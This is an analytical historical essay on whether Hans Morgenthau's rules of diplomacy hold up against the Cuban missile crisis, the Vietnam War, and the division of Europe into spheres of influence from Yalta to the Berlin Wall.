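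The secret bargain fits most of his conditions. Kennedy gave up an undoubted right to keep missiles in Turkey and gained something much more valuable. He negotiated in private, overruled his generals, and gave Khrushchev a concession that the Soviet leader could describe at home as a success. The bargain fits the rule about public opinion less well. With congressional elections ten days away, Kennedy hid the exchange from Americans instead of trying to persuade them that it was fair, and his former aides kept denying it for more than twenty years.

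The secrecy misled most Americans, who concluded that Khrushchev had backed down because Kennedy stood firm and threatened force. Lyndon Johnson, who as president would send American troops to fight in Vietnam, was not among the few advisers who knew about the private assurance.

### How the great powers treated Turkey and Castro

Kennedy did not ask the Turkish government before he promised to remove the Jupiters. The Turks had opposed an exchange, because the missiles were a visible sign that the United States would defend them. In early 1963 American officials told them that a submarine with Polaris missiles would patrol the Mediterranean instead, and they accepted. A submarine was much harder to destroy than a Jupiter standing in the open, so Turkey's defence did not suffer. Its leaders' pride would have been hurt, though, if they had known that the removal was part of a deal with the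 Soviets.

Castro was a more dangerous ally. On the night of 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded, the Soviet Union should strike them first with nuclear weapons. He also ordered Cuban gunners to fire on low-flying American planes. The letter appalled Khrushchev, who settled with Kennedy without consulting Castro. Castro was furious when he learned of the settlement from the media.

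Castro could still make trouble for the settlement. Kennedy had made his promise not to invade conditional on inspections in Cuba, and Castro refused to let inspectors in. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, spent most of November in Havana trying to calm him. American pilots instead counted the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships, and Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November once Khrushchev had also agreed to withdraw his bombers. Kennedy never formalized the promise as Khrushchev wanted, but neither he nor his successors invaded.

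If Castro had been able to veto the settlement, the crisis would have lasted longer and might have ended much worse. The rule about weak allies worked well for the two great powers, and arguably for everyone else. But it still favors strong states, since Cubans and Turks would have been among the first to die in a war and neither government had any say in the terms.

### Good diplomacy, fear and luck

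It is harder to show that following the rules caused the outcome. Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev told his colleagues they would have to withdraw the missiles before Dobrynin's report of the meeting reached them. If so, the concession on the Jupiters made the retreat easier to accept but didn't decide it. Khrushchev feared an imminent American attack, knew his forces in the Caribbean would lose, and did not want to start a nuclear war to save them. He might have withdrawn the missiles even if the American president had been less skilful.

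Neither side had given up its crusading spirit, either. Kennedy still hoped to get rid of Castro, and Khrushchev still expected communism to triumph. If Morgenthau's rules had to be followed in strict order, the two should not have been able to compromise on anything. They managed it because both were frightened enough to set the wider contest aside for a few days, much as exhaustion had led enemies to compromise in 1648. Some of the habits Morgenthau wanted lasted a little longer, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

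Luck mattered too, especially on 27 October. American destroyers were dropping small warning charges around a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some of those aboard, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him down. The same day, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The Soviet crew that shot down the plane over Cuba had acted without permission from Moscow.

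Kennedy was also luckier than he knew in rejecting the invasion. His intelligence agencies thought there were about 10,000 Soviet soldiers in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, with dozens of short-range nuclear weapons they might have used against a landing force.

Civilian control in Washington could not have stopped a frightened submarine captain. Kennedy's diplomacy kept the most dangerous option in reserve and ended the confrontation before many more such accidents could happen. The popular story of the crisis credits his diplomacy with more, but this may well have been enough to prevent a war.

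### Which rules the Americans broke in Vietnam

After France lost its war in Indochina in 1954, an international conference divided Vietnam between a communist North under Ho Chi Minh and a non-communist South. The United States supported the South with money and advisers. In early 1965, with the southern government close to collapse, President Johnson began bombing the North and sent in combat troops. By 1968, more than half a million American troops were in the country. The last combat units left in 1973, and the North conquered the South two years later.

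In later editions of *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau called Indochina the "outstanding contemporary example" of a position with no safe way back or forward. A Pentagon memorandum of March 1965 supports this. In it, John McNaughton, a senior aide to McNamara, estimated that seventy per cent of the American purpose in Vietnam was to avoid a humiliating defeat, twenty per cent was to keep the territory out of Chinese hands, and ten per cent was to give the South Vietnamese a better life. Withdrawal risked that humiliation, and the Americans could not easily advance either, because an invasion of the North might have brought in China, as had happened in Korea in 1950.

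American policy in Vietnam first went wrong on the fundamental rules. American leaders saw the war as part of a worldwide struggle against communism and tended to treat Ho as an agent of Moscow or Beijing. Ho was a communist, but he had also spent decades fighting for Vietnamese independence. Uniting the country was a vital interest for the North, while South Vietnam was one of dozens of American commitments. Had American planners followed Morgenthau's third step, they would have expected the North to accept losses that the American public would not.

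Officials also defended the war as a duty, citing the 1954 treaty for the defence of South-East Asia and South Vietnam's right to ask for help. Even if their legal case was good, it had no bearing on whether the United States could win without unreasonable losses.

Vietnam also tested the rule against letting a weak ally make decisions for a stronger one. In October 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, reached draft terms with North Vietnam, but President Nguyen Van Thieu of South Vietnam rejected them. Nixon reopened the talks, bombed Hanoi in December, and in January 1973 accepted much the same terms after threatening to sign without Thieu. Thieu had sound reasons for objecting, since the agreement left northern soldiers inside his country. But he was defending his own interests, not America's, and for three months his objections helped keep the Americans in a war they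 had decided to leave.

Johnson did not lead public opinion well either. In July 1965 he approved a large increase in troops and announced it at an ordinary press conference, where he denied that his policy had changed. He feared that the right would accuse him of losing Vietnam as it had accused Truman of losing China, and that an open debate would endanger his social programmes. By 1968 many voters no longer believed what he told them about the war.

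The rule about the armed forces fits Vietnam least well. Generals asked for more troops and heavier bombing, but civilians chose the war and limited how the generals could fight it. In 1954 the Army's chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, helped persuade President Eisenhower to stay out of Indochina. Time's *The Military*, a wartime article, complained that preparing for the "worst plausible case" would, if planners applied the doctrine to everything, leave the country bankrupt or its people in bomb shelters. McNamara, a former car executive, devised that doctrine. Morgenthau was right that seeking total victory leaves no room for compromise, but wrong to treat this as mainly a soldiers' habit.

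### What Morgenthau proposed and what it cost him

Morgenthau warned against a land war in Vietnam well before Johnson sent combat troops. In May 1962, when the United States had only several thousand advisers there, he argued in *Commentary* magazine that it might be drifting into another Korean War.

Morgenthau set out an alternative in the *New York Times Magazine* in April 1965, a few weeks after the first Marines landed. He argued that the United States should accept that China was bound to be the leading power on the Asian mainland and stop trying to contain it with a ring of small military allies. It should strengthen Asia's neutral countries by other means, and judge each communist government by how it affected American interests instead of by its doctrine. In Vietnam this meant negotiating a settlement that would let the Americans leave without too much embarrassment. Morgenthau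 accepted that the whole country might become communist. He thought that Ho could turn out like Tito, the communist leader of Yugoslavia who took no orders from Moscow, and that such a Vietnam might be a better barrier to China than a South Vietnam that depended on American soldiers.

The proposal's obvious weakness was what would happen to the South Vietnamese. After 1975 the new government sent hundreds of thousands of people to prison camps, and even more fled by sea. Morgenthau could answer that the war had killed far more people and had only delayed the result. He proved largely right about relations with China, which fought a border war with Vietnam in 1979, four years after the Americans had gone.

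Because Morgenthau opposed the Vietnam War, the officials he most wanted to persuade stopped listening to him. He lost his position as a consultant to the Defense Department in 1965, and Johnson's staff collected material to discredit him in an effort known as "Project Morgenthau". In a televised debate that June, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, used some of his old writings against him, pointing out that Morgenthau had once praised the achievements of Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's first president, and had predicted a communist takeover of Laos that had not happened. Morgenthau replied that being wrong about Laos did not make him wrong about Vietnam. He kept his chair at Chicago and became one of the best-known critics of the war.

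### Whether the rules are empty

Bundy's tactic points to a problem with the nine rules. If Morgenthau could misjudge Laos while following them, they may be too vague to guide anyone, and he may have decided only afterwards who had broken them.

The first vague term is "vital interests." Morgenthau confined them to a country's territory and institutions, but he also thought the United States should stop any single power from dominating Europe, because such a power could eventually threaten America. That addition is sensible but broad. Kissinger, the other famous realist of the period, argued in 1969 that the presence of half a million Americans had made Vietnam important whatever its original value. If the United States abandoned an ally there, he thought, other countries would stop relying on its promises and the balance of power would become less stable. Morgenthau replied in effect that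 a great power loses more prestige by persisting in a mistake than by ending it. Both men claimed to be defending the national interest. They disagreed about how foreign governments would react to a withdrawal, and nothing in the nine rules shows which of them was right.

When South Vietnam fell, Cambodia and Laos also came under communist rule, but Thailand and the other countries of the region did not. America's alliances in Europe and with Japan survived. This is some evidence for Morgenthau's view, although a defender of the war could say that the years of fighting had given Thailand and its neighbours time to grow stronger.

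Governments often don't know their own vital interests in advance. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a line in the Pacific that the United States would defend, and it left out South Korea. When North Korea invaded that June, President Truman sent troops within days. A list of vital interests that a government abandons as soon as someone attacks is not much use to its diplomats and may mislead its enemies.

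The Munich agreement of 1938 is a more serious problem for Morgenthau. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had no wish to crusade against Nazism. He did not consider the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia vital to Britain, he tried to understand German grievances, and he refused to let a weak country decide whether Britain went to war. He could have claimed to follow most of the nine rules. Morgenthau still regarded appeasement as a classic example of failure, because Hitler wanted to overturn the whole European order and each concession encouraged him to demand more.

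He would reply that both sides have to follow the fundamental rules, and Hitler followed none of them. Britain had also not backed its diplomacy with adequate power. This answers the charge that the rules recommend Munich, but it means that a government must find out whether its opponent has limited aims before it can use the rules. Lebow, in *Hans J. Morgenthau*, notes that by Morgenthau's own account statesmen have no easy way to recognise one another's motives. Although American officials in 1965 and Morgenthau could all have recited the same rules, the officials thought they were facing another Hitler and Morgenthau thought they were facing another Tito.

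Morgenthau never claimed that the rules could replace judgement. He wrote that "no formula stands ready for automatic application" to the hardest task, compromise over secondary interests. Norman Graebner's review of the fifth edition quotes a preface in which Morgenthau said that international politics could be understood in theory only "within relatively narrow limits". When critics pointed out that governments often ignored realist advice, he answered that his theory was a standard for judging policies, not a description of all of them. Lebow finds this unsatisfactory, since Morgenthau also claimed that his theory fitted the facts. The same complaint applies to the rules. No failure can count against them if they are only an ideal, but if breaking them tends to cause disasters, someone has to be able to identify the breaches beforehand.

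Some breaches are easy to identify early. An official can ask, before or during a crisis, whether the president has publicly promised something he can't deliver, whether an ally can block a settlement, who is setting the war aims, and what the other side could tell its own people if it gave way. Kennedy and his advisers asked several of these questions in October 1962. McNaughton's memorandum shows that a Pentagon official understood the problem of losing face in Vietnam before most American troops had arrived. Morgenthau also warned in advance in his articles of 1962 and 1965, though he had got some things wrong about Diem and Laos.

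War on the Rocks says the rules would greatly reduce unforced errors but would not prevent misperception, which seems about right. They are a useful checklist for a government that already knows what it must defend and has an opponent willing to settle, but much less help in deciding what is vital or whether an opponent can be satisfied. Governments can reduce some of that uncertainty by agreeing in advance, openly or tacitly, which places each will fight for, as the great powers tried to do in Europe after 1944.

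## Spheres of influence: dividing Europe, 1944 to 1963

A sphere of influence is a region where rivals accept, openly or tacitly, that one great power predominates. Morgenthau wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on such regions because he thought each could then protect its vital interests without threatening the other's. Russia Matters' *Debate* (2020) quotes the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who compares a sphere to a shadow that a predominant state casts over its neighbours. Great powers have traditionally expected weaker states on their borders to defer to them, and other great powers to respect this.

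### How dividing territory could prevent a war

In a simplified example, five small countries lie in a row between two great powers, with country 1 next to West and country 5 next to East. West has a military base in country 5, and East has one in country 1. Neither base would survive the first week of a war, but each alarms the power next door, which can't be sure how its rival intends to use it. In the text that IR Folks from Times Past reproduces, Morgenthau called such outlying positions liabilities and advised both powers to leave them. West then makes clear that it will fight for country 1, and East does the same for country 5. Each has drawn a line that the other can't cross without war, and Morgenthau thought that the further apart these lines were, the safer both powers would be.

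That leaves countries 2, 3 and 4, which neither power needs for its own safety. Morgenthau thought the hardest work began here. Each power has to allow the other some influence there without letting it absorb these countries. Each also has to keep its rival's influence small in the countries nearest its own line, without absorbing them itself. If East slowly takes over country 4, West will start to worry about country 3, and the two powers will soon be back where they began.

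Governments can accept a rival's sphere openly, in a treaty or a private understanding. The rival then knows what has been conceded, but the government that signs has to defend the bargain to its own voters and to the people left in the rival's sphere. It can avoid this by accepting the sphere tacitly, protesting in public while doing nothing to interfere. But then the rival and the people inside the sphere have to guess how far the acceptance goes. A neutral buffer belongs to neither power. Both withdraw their troops, and the country keeps a government of its own choosing but promises to join no alliance. It stays neutral only as long as both powers prefer its neutrality to fighting over it.

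### The percentages of 1944

Churchill openly proposed dividing influence in the Balkans when he met Stalin in Moscow on 9 October 1944. The Red Army was moving through the Balkans, and Churchill wanted to keep it out of Greece, which lay on Britain's route to the Suez Canal. By Churchill's account, he wrote figures for each side's share on half a sheet of paper and pushed it across the table, and Stalin ticked it with a blue pencil.

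| Country | Soviet share | Share of Britain and others | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | 10% | Moscow imposed a communist-led government in March 1945 |
| Greece | 10% | 90% | British troops defeated the communist-led resistance in Athens |
| Bulgaria | 75% | 25% | Communists took full control |
| Hungary | 50% | 50% | Communists lost a free election in 1945 but ruled alone by 1949 |
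| Yugoslavia | 50% | 50% | Tito's communists took power, then broke with Stalin in 1948 |

The two foreign ministers haggled over the next two days, and Molotov got the Soviet share of influence in both Bulgaria and Hungary raised to 80 per cent. Nobody explained what having ten per cent of the influence in Romania would mean in practice.

Churchill and Stalin kept to the part of the bargain that mattered to both of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that the Russians did not interfere when British troops disarmed the pro-communist forces in Greece and installed a government friendly to Britain. When Moscow forced a new government on the Romanian king in early 1945, Churchill told Roosevelt he did not want to press the matter, because Stalin could answer that he had left the British alone in Greece.

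The figures for the countries in the middle meant little in the end. The Red Army occupied Hungary, so the Soviet Union gained control of all of it. In Yugoslavia the communists had largely won their own war, and by 1948 neither side controlled them. The agreement succeeded where it confirmed control that one side's army could already impose, but Churchill and Stalin's attempts to share influence failed.

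### Poland at Yalta

Poland was more difficult, because Britain had gone to war in 1939 over its independence. When Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta in February 1945, the Red Army held nearly all of the country. Two governments claimed to represent it, a communist-led one that Stalin had set up and another that had spent the war in London. The FDR Library's *FDR at Yalta* observes that the argument over Poland in the tense session on 6 February raised every question about the postwar order, including whether a world peace organisation could replace great-power spheres. Stalin said that Germany had attacked Russia through Poland twice in thirty years, and that a friendly Polish government was therefore a matter of life and death for his country.

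According to American Diplomacy's *Roosevelt and the Wartime Summit Conferences with Stalin* (1998), Roosevelt had no illusions about Stalin's regime. His priorities were Soviet help against Japan and Soviet support for his plan for the United Nations, and he largely got both. The three leaders agreed that Stalin's Polish government would take in some other Poles and hold free elections. They also signed a Declaration on Liberated Europe, which promised representative government to the peoples they had freed. According to the article, Stalin made a mistake by signing it, presumably because it gave his critics a written promise to hold him to.

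Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, complained that the Russians could stretch the Polish agreement all the way from Yalta to Washington without technically breaking it. The Polish communists jailed many of their opponents and rigged the election of January 1947. Kennedy and Khrushchev later managed to maintain two versions of their bargain over Cuba, but the two versions of the Yalta agreement differed over who would govern Poland, and they came into conflict as soon as Stalin acted on his.

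Roosevelt could have frankly conceded Poland to Stalin. Just before the Yalta conference, George Kennan, then a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, suggested something similar in a letter to his friend Charles Bohlen, Roosevelt's interpreter. Kennan wanted to divide Europe openly into spheres of influence, with each side keeping out of the other's. Bohlen answered that a democracy could not make that kind of foreign policy. The New York Review of Books, in a review of a history of the period by Hugh Thomas, similarly reports that Washington could in theory have recognised Soviet dominance earlier, but that Americans, like many of the English, "believed in Polish freedom".

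American leaders were more willing to accept a divided Europe than they said in public. The diplomatic historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *History Teaches*, was struck by a remark President Truman made at Potsdam in July 1945. Truman expected to "have a Slav Europe for a long time to come" and did not think this would be "so bad". At the same conference, the Americans proposed that each occupying power take reparations mainly from its own zone of Germany, which made it easier to run the zones as separate countries. Trachtenberg concludes that Truman's government had little trouble accepting a divided Germany. If so, the two powers had the basis for a settlement in 1945, but no American politician could defend it in public.

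### Lippmann and Morgenthau ask for a settlement

Walter Lippmann, the best-known American newspaper columnist of his day, anticipated the problem in *U.S. Foreign Policy* (1943), in a passage that Partisan Review (1968) reprints. The passage deals with the "borderland" running south from Finland through Sweden and Poland. Lippmann wrote that peace would depend on whether the great powers settled it "by consent or by pressure, dictation, and diplomatic violence". He also warned that if Russia threatened its neighbours' liberty, Britain and America would start to support those who resisted.

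By 1947 Kennan had changed his emphasis and was arguing, in an anonymous article in *Foreign Affairs*, that the United States should contain Soviet pressure wherever it appeared until the Soviet system mellowed or broke up. Lippmann replied in a series of columns, which he published as *The Cold War* (1947). He thought containment would let Moscow choose the battlefields and would tie the United States to many weak client states along the Soviet border that it could neither control nor abandon.

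Lippmann argued that communist parties had taken power in eastern Europe because the Red Army was there. His alternative was for American diplomats to concentrate on getting it out. He thought the Russians would leave only if the Americans and British also left Germany, and he was prepared to pay for the Soviet withdrawal, with reparations if necessary. Once the Red Army was behind its own frontier, he reasoned, it could return only by openly invading, which American air power could deter.

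Morgenthau took up the case after the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. In May 1950 he published "On Negotiating with the Russians" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists from the wartime bomb project, and he expanded the argument the next year in *In Defense of the National Interest*. According to The Spectator (1952), Morgenthau thought the United States was overestimating its strength and wasting it by trying to defend democratic values everywhere. He thought it should have concentrated solely on a settlement with Moscow that divided the world into spheres of influence, which he considered the only alternative to a third world war.

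Morgenthau's proposal was less ambitious than Lippmann's. Morgenthau wanted both sides to recognise the military division of Europe, which Lippmann wanted to undo. The Spectator called Morgenthau a useful corrective to American moralising but said he exaggerated in the opposite direction, because relations among nations cannot be reduced to equations of power.

Acheson, by then Secretary of State, wanted the West to build up its strength before it negotiated. In September 1950 the American, British and French governments declared West Germany's government the only one entitled to speak for the German nation. *Hans Morgenthau and the National Interest* (2016) points out that this prevented any agreement on spheres of influence, because the Western governments could hardly recognise a Soviet sphere in Germany while denying that East Germany had a legitimate government.

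### Withdrawal from Korea and from Austria

The powers that occupied Korea and Austria in 1945 later withdrew their troops from both countries. War followed in Korea, but Austria has been at peace ever since.

In August 1945 two American officers with a small map chose the 38th parallel as the line where Soviet and American troops would divide Korea, and Stalin accepted it. His soldiers left the north by the end of 1948, and nearly all the Americans had left the south by the summer of 1949. These withdrawals were roughly what Morgenthau's mechanism required of powers holding distant positions they could not easily defend. But the United States did not say it would fight for South Korea, which Acheson left outside the American defensive line in the Pacific. In the spring of 1950 Stalin gave the northern leader, Kim Il Sung, permission to invade.

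The Americans then made a similar mistake in the other direction. After driving the northern army back over the parallel by October, they advanced towards the Chinese border, and China sent in troops. Dissent's *Berlin and Geneva* describes this as roughly symmetrical, since the Americans blocked one attempt to change the status quo and the Chinese then blocked another. Each side learned where the other would fight, but only after two to three million people had died. The armistice line of 1953 ran close to the old one.

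Austria's prospects looked little better in 1945. The four victorious powers had divided the country and its capital into zones, as they had done in Germany. But the Austrians had a single elected government for the whole country, and neither Moscow nor Washington expected Austria's seven million people to decide the balance of power. In April 1955 the Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, went to Moscow and promised that his country would be neutral on the Swiss model. Austria also agreed to deliver oil and $150 million worth of goods in exchange for businesses the Russians had seized. The four powers signed the State Treaty on 15 May and withdrew their troops by the autumn, and the Austrian parliament then declared permanent neutrality.

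The treaty gave both sides something they wanted. The Soviet Union kept Austria out of NATO and out of any union with West Germany, while the Western powers got a democracy that traded mostly with them. Unlike Korea, Austria had no rival government waiting to reunite it by force once foreign soldiers left.

In March 1952 Stalin had offered a similar settlement for Germany, which would reunite, have its own army and join no alliance. The Western governments replied that free elections had to come first, and the exchange of notes produced no agreement. Historians still disagree about whether he meant it. Even if he did, a reunited Germany of about seventy million people would have been much harder to keep neutral, because whichever side it later joined would dominate Europe.

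### Hungary in 1956

On 23 October 1956, students in Budapest began a revolt against Hungary's communist government. The prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced on 1 November that Hungary was leaving the Soviet alliance and would be neutral. He was asking for the status Austria had obtained a year earlier. Soviet tanks attacked Budapest on 4 November. About 2,500 Hungarians died, and some 200,000 fled the country.

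President Eisenhower's party had campaigned in 1952 on "liberating" eastern Europe, and some broadcasts by the American-funded Radio Free Europe had encouraged Hungarians to expect help. But Eisenhower would not risk nuclear war over Hungary. On 27 October his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said in a speech that the United States did not see eastern European countries as potential military allies, and American diplomats made sure Moscow noticed. According to Dissent, the Americans then had the Soviet Union "condemned" at least ten times in the UN General Assembly, but took no step that might have got its troops out. They had done even less during the East German revolt of June 1953.

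The United States treated Hungary as part of a Soviet sphere while denying that any such sphere existed. This prevented a war between the two great powers. But some Hungarians had believed American public statements, and they fought on in the expectation of help that was never coming. Morgenthau's open division of Europe would at least have spared them that mistake, though they would also have known in advance that nobody would strongly object if the Soviets sent in tanks.

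### Kennan's lectures and Acheson's reply

Kennan drew a different conclusion from Hungary. In his Reith Lectures on BBC radio in late 1957, he argued that eastern Europe could not become free while Soviet soldiers remained there, and that they would not leave while American forces were in West Germany. He proposed that both sides withdraw and that Germany reunite outside either alliance. Because he believed the main Soviet threat was political, he thought the countries they left could rely on local militias, which would make any occupation miserable. He had come to accept much of Lippmann's criticism of him from ten years earlier.

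The lectures caused an uproar. Acheson, now out of office, said in a statement in January 1958 that Kennan had never grasped the realities of power and took a rather mystical attitude towards them. In *Foreign Affairs* that April, he argued that the withdrawal would be unequal, because the Russians would go back a few hundred miles while the Americans would cross an ocean, and Congress would then be unlikely to let them return. He thought a neutral Germany might also make its own deal with Moscow. And if communist governments in eastern Europe began to fall once Soviet troops had left, he expected the troops to come back, as they had in Hungary.

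His argument about distance was strong, and Korea supported it. Kennan could point to Austria, and he was right that no amount of NATO strength would free Poland. But he was asking western Europeans to give up protection that worked in exchange for a Soviet promise about other countries. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, would not consider it, and neither would Washington.

### Berlin, 1958 to 1961

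The division of Germany left Berlin about a hundred miles inside East Germany, with American, British and French troops holding the city's western half. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops and make West Berlin a "free city". If they refused, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the roads to Berlin. The Western powers would then have to deal with a government they did not recognise or force their way through.

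In *The Problem of German Reunification*, Morgenthau (1960) called Berlin a symbol of the real dispute over whether the division of Europe was permanent and legitimate. Western troops in the old capital showed that the West considered the division temporary. He thought the Western powers should discuss only practical arrangements, because negotiating about their right to be there would put both the right and the symbol in doubt. Yet he also told them to reconcile themselves to a divided Germany. He feared that Moscow could outbid them for German loyalty whenever it liked, by offering to reunite the country and return the eastern provinces it had lost in 1945.

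Accepting Germany's division was hard to reconcile with keeping troops in Berlin as a sign that it wouldn't last. *No Bold Words*, a critical review of Morgenthau's work, quotes him in 1961 still wanting any acceptance of East Germany to be compatible with the American "commitment to the unification of Germany". Morgenthau (1962) moved a little further toward accepting the division, writing in *Partisan Review* that containment had protected the military line of 1945, but that the West had been unable to reunite Germany or change its eastern frontiers. He now believed that continuing to promise these things endangered either the peace or containment itself.

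Critics doubted that the West would get anything for dropping the promises. Time's *The Real German Question* argued that accepting Poland's new border with Germany, without at least a guarantee of eventual German unity, would plant "the seeds of future war". According to *Three Challenges to the West*, the hope of reunification sustained West Berliners, who would lose heart if the West recognised partition, and nothing would stop Moscow from threatening the city again afterwards. But on the border, at least, the promises had already lost most of their meaning. As Dissent's *The So-Called Berlin Question* pointed out, the Western alliance was an obstacle to German claims because it held West Germany within its existing frontiers.

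Khrushchev had a more pressing reason to act. Some two and a half million East Germans had left for the West since 1949, most of the later ones by crossing into West Berlin and flying out. Commentary's *Taking Stock After Geneva* gives two conditions for a line to hold between hostile powers. The more aggressive power must prefer the status quo to open conflict, and nobody must be able to change the status quo without open conflict. These conditions were written with communist pressure in mind, but in Berlin the second one failed to Moscow's disadvantage, because East Germany was losing its doctors and engineers through an open border without any fighting.

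In a speech on 25 July 1961, Kennedy said he would fight for West Berlin, but he made no such commitment to East Berlin or to free movement between the two. On 13 August the East Germans began to close the border, first with barbed wire and then with a wall. Kennedy told an aide that a wall was much better than a war. In October American and Soviet tanks faced each other overnight at a crossing point, until Kennedy and Khrushchev privately arranged to pull them back.

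The Berlin Wall trapped about seventeen million people. It also ended the refugee crisis, which had been Khrushchev's most urgent reason for disturbing the status quo. This was an ugly result for the theory of spheres, since the line became stable only when soldiers began shooting people who tried to cross it.

### Trachtenberg's explanation of the peace

For Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the great puzzle of the Cold War is why the two governments came so close to fighting over the division of Europe if both had accepted it since 1945. He argues that the German question, above all whether Germany would have nuclear weapons, was central to the conflict, and that Europe became fairly stable only once the powers had resolved that question.

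On this reading, a West Germany without nuclear weapons depended on the United States and could not challenge the new frontiers, whatever its politicians said about them. If it had its own bombs, it might act alone, perhaps by intervening in an East German revolt. Eisenhower hoped to bring American troops home eventually and have the western Europeans defend themselves, and he was willing to share nuclear weapons with them. In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to equip its forces to use such weapons within NATO. Khrushchev issued his ultimatum eight months later. In this account, he put pressure on Berlin, where the Western powers were weakest, to make them restrain Bonn.

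Trachtenberg's *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010) describes the bargain Kennedy wanted with the Soviet Union. The United States would recognise the Soviets' special position in eastern Europe and keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power. In return, the Soviets would accept the status quo in central Europe, especially in Berlin. When Khrushchev saw in mid-1961 what Kennedy was offering, he took it as a sign of fear and kept the Berlin crisis going to see what more he could get. He let the matter drop only after the Cuban missile crisis. In August 1963 West Germany joined the treaty banning most nuclear tests, which made it much harder for the country to develop a bomb. American troops stayed on its soil, but no one ever signed a document setting out the whole bargain.

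The evidence for Kennedy's aims is stronger than the evidence for Khrushchev's fears. Trachtenberg says he took the idea about Soviet motives from the historian Adam Ulam, who "did not give much evidence" for it, but that it rang true. Trachtenberg's own documents are mostly Western. Khrushchev often complained about German nuclear weapons, but the refugees leaving East Germany would have been reason enough to threaten Berlin.

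The settlement of 1963 was also incomplete, and Moscow went on worrying about the German bomb for several more years. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) recounts that Adenauer had renounced the development of nuclear weapons in West Germany in 1954, as a condition of joining NATO. Then for several years in the 1960s the allies discussed a fleet with crews from several NATO countries, which would have given the Germans a limited say over its missiles. The German Historical Institute places West Germany's renunciation of the nuclear option in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not in the test ban.

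A simpler explanation is that both governments were afraid. *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* argues that the invention of the bomb did not by itself transform international politics, but that mutual deterrence later affected how the superpowers behaved. An H-Diplo review of a volume to which Trachtenberg contributed likewise reports that the book links détente to the sobering effect of the Cuban missile crisis.

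Fear of nuclear war explains why neither side attacked, but it doesn't fully explain why the threats over Berlin stopped. Both governments already had hydrogen bombs in 1958, and Khrushchev threatened the city anyway. After 1963 he and his successors had less to gain from such threats, because the Wall had stopped the refugees and the United States was keeping West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Trachtenberg is probably right that the settlement mattered, though it worked together with deterrence and might not have lasted a year without it.

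The resulting peace also differed from the one Morgenthau had designed. He wanted a wide space between the two lines, but in Germany the armies stood within sight of each other for decades. Both powers had pulled back in Korea, and war broke out there. American soldiers seem to have made the line in Germany more believable than distance would have, as Acheson had argued against Kennan.

### The people inside the sphere

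In Riga, Latvia, in 2005, President George W. Bush compared Yalta to the Munich agreement and the Nazi-Soviet pact as a betrayal of eastern Europe. Poles and Hungarians had no say when three foreign leaders discussed their future. They then lived under dictatorships for more than forty years, so realists who call this stability have to explain who benefited from it.

The National Interest's *The Yalta Myth* calls Bush's comparison "an outrageous misstatement". Stalin's army already held Poland, so Roosevelt and Churchill did not give it to him, and they could have taken it back only by starting another war on Polish soil. Morgenthau would have added that a statesman is responsible for the consequences of his acts, and does not act morally if he risks millions of lives for a principle he can't enforce.

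This is a good defence of what the Western powers did about Poland in 1945, but it doesn't show that they should have recognised the result as legitimate, which Morgenthau's open settlement came close to requiring. A government can leave a sphere alone without endorsing it. The United States never recognised the 1940 Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The refusal did Washington very little harm and freed nobody at the time, but it left the three countries with a better legal claim when they became independent again in 1991.

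Not every country that accepted Soviet predominance suffered as Poland did. Finland signed a treaty with Moscow in 1948 and took care not to offend it, which sometimes meant restricting its own press, but it kept free elections and a market economy. If the Western powers had bargained earlier and harder, they might have got similar terms for Czechoslovakia, which had no Soviet garrison and was governed by an elected coalition until the communists seized power in February 1948. This is a guess, because Stalin's reasons for treating Finland more gently are not well understood.

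The moral objection also weakens the realists' own case for stability. East Germans rebelled in 1953 and Hungarians in 1956, and either revolt could have drawn in the West. A great power that holds its sphere by force has to keep using force, because the people inside never agreed to the bargain and can upset it at a time neither great power has chosen.

### Unclear edges and the contest in Asia and Africa

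Most of the dangerous moments came in places that were not clearly in either sphere. Korea was outside the American defense line until the invasion led the United States to defend it. West Berlin was a Western enclave inside the Soviet sphere. A defender of spheres could argue that these cases show the need for clearer lines, and Kennedy's careful wording in July 1961 suggests that a leader can clarify a boundary without a treaty. But governments often leave boundaries vague on purpose, because if the Americans name the places they will defend, they also tell Moscow which places it can have.

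In Asia and Africa there was often no clear boundary between spheres to settle. Morgenthau himself wrote in his 1962 article that the Cold War in Europe concerned territory and a line between armies, while elsewhere it concerned which way poor and newly independent countries would lean politically. He thought the United States was at a disadvantage in those countries. It was a rich Western country allied with colonial powers, and people who had just got rid of European rulers suspected that American aid was colonialism in disguise. The communists also had disciplined parties that could steer a revolution, whereas Americans tended to distrust revolutions because they could not control the outcome.

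A military line can't stop a coup or an election. When Belgium left the Congo in 1960, its new leaders split within weeks, and Washington and Moscow backed rival factions in a country that neither had ever claimed. This was the kind of change without open conflict that Commentary said a line could not survive. Morgenthau's answer was that most such places were not vital to either power, so both could lose them without serious harm. He was probably right about the Congo, but neither government believed it at the time. His theory works only if both sides have already given up the crusading spirit and can accept their losses calmly.

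### Why the argument has come back

For about twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials described spheres of influence as a thing of the past. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 revived the debate over them. The political scientist John Mearsheimer blamed the West for extending its alliances to Russia's border. His critics replied that Russia's neighbours had asked to join NATO because they feared Russia. Russia Matters found in 2020 that experts broadly agreed on what a sphere of influence is, but not on whether any country has a right to claim one.

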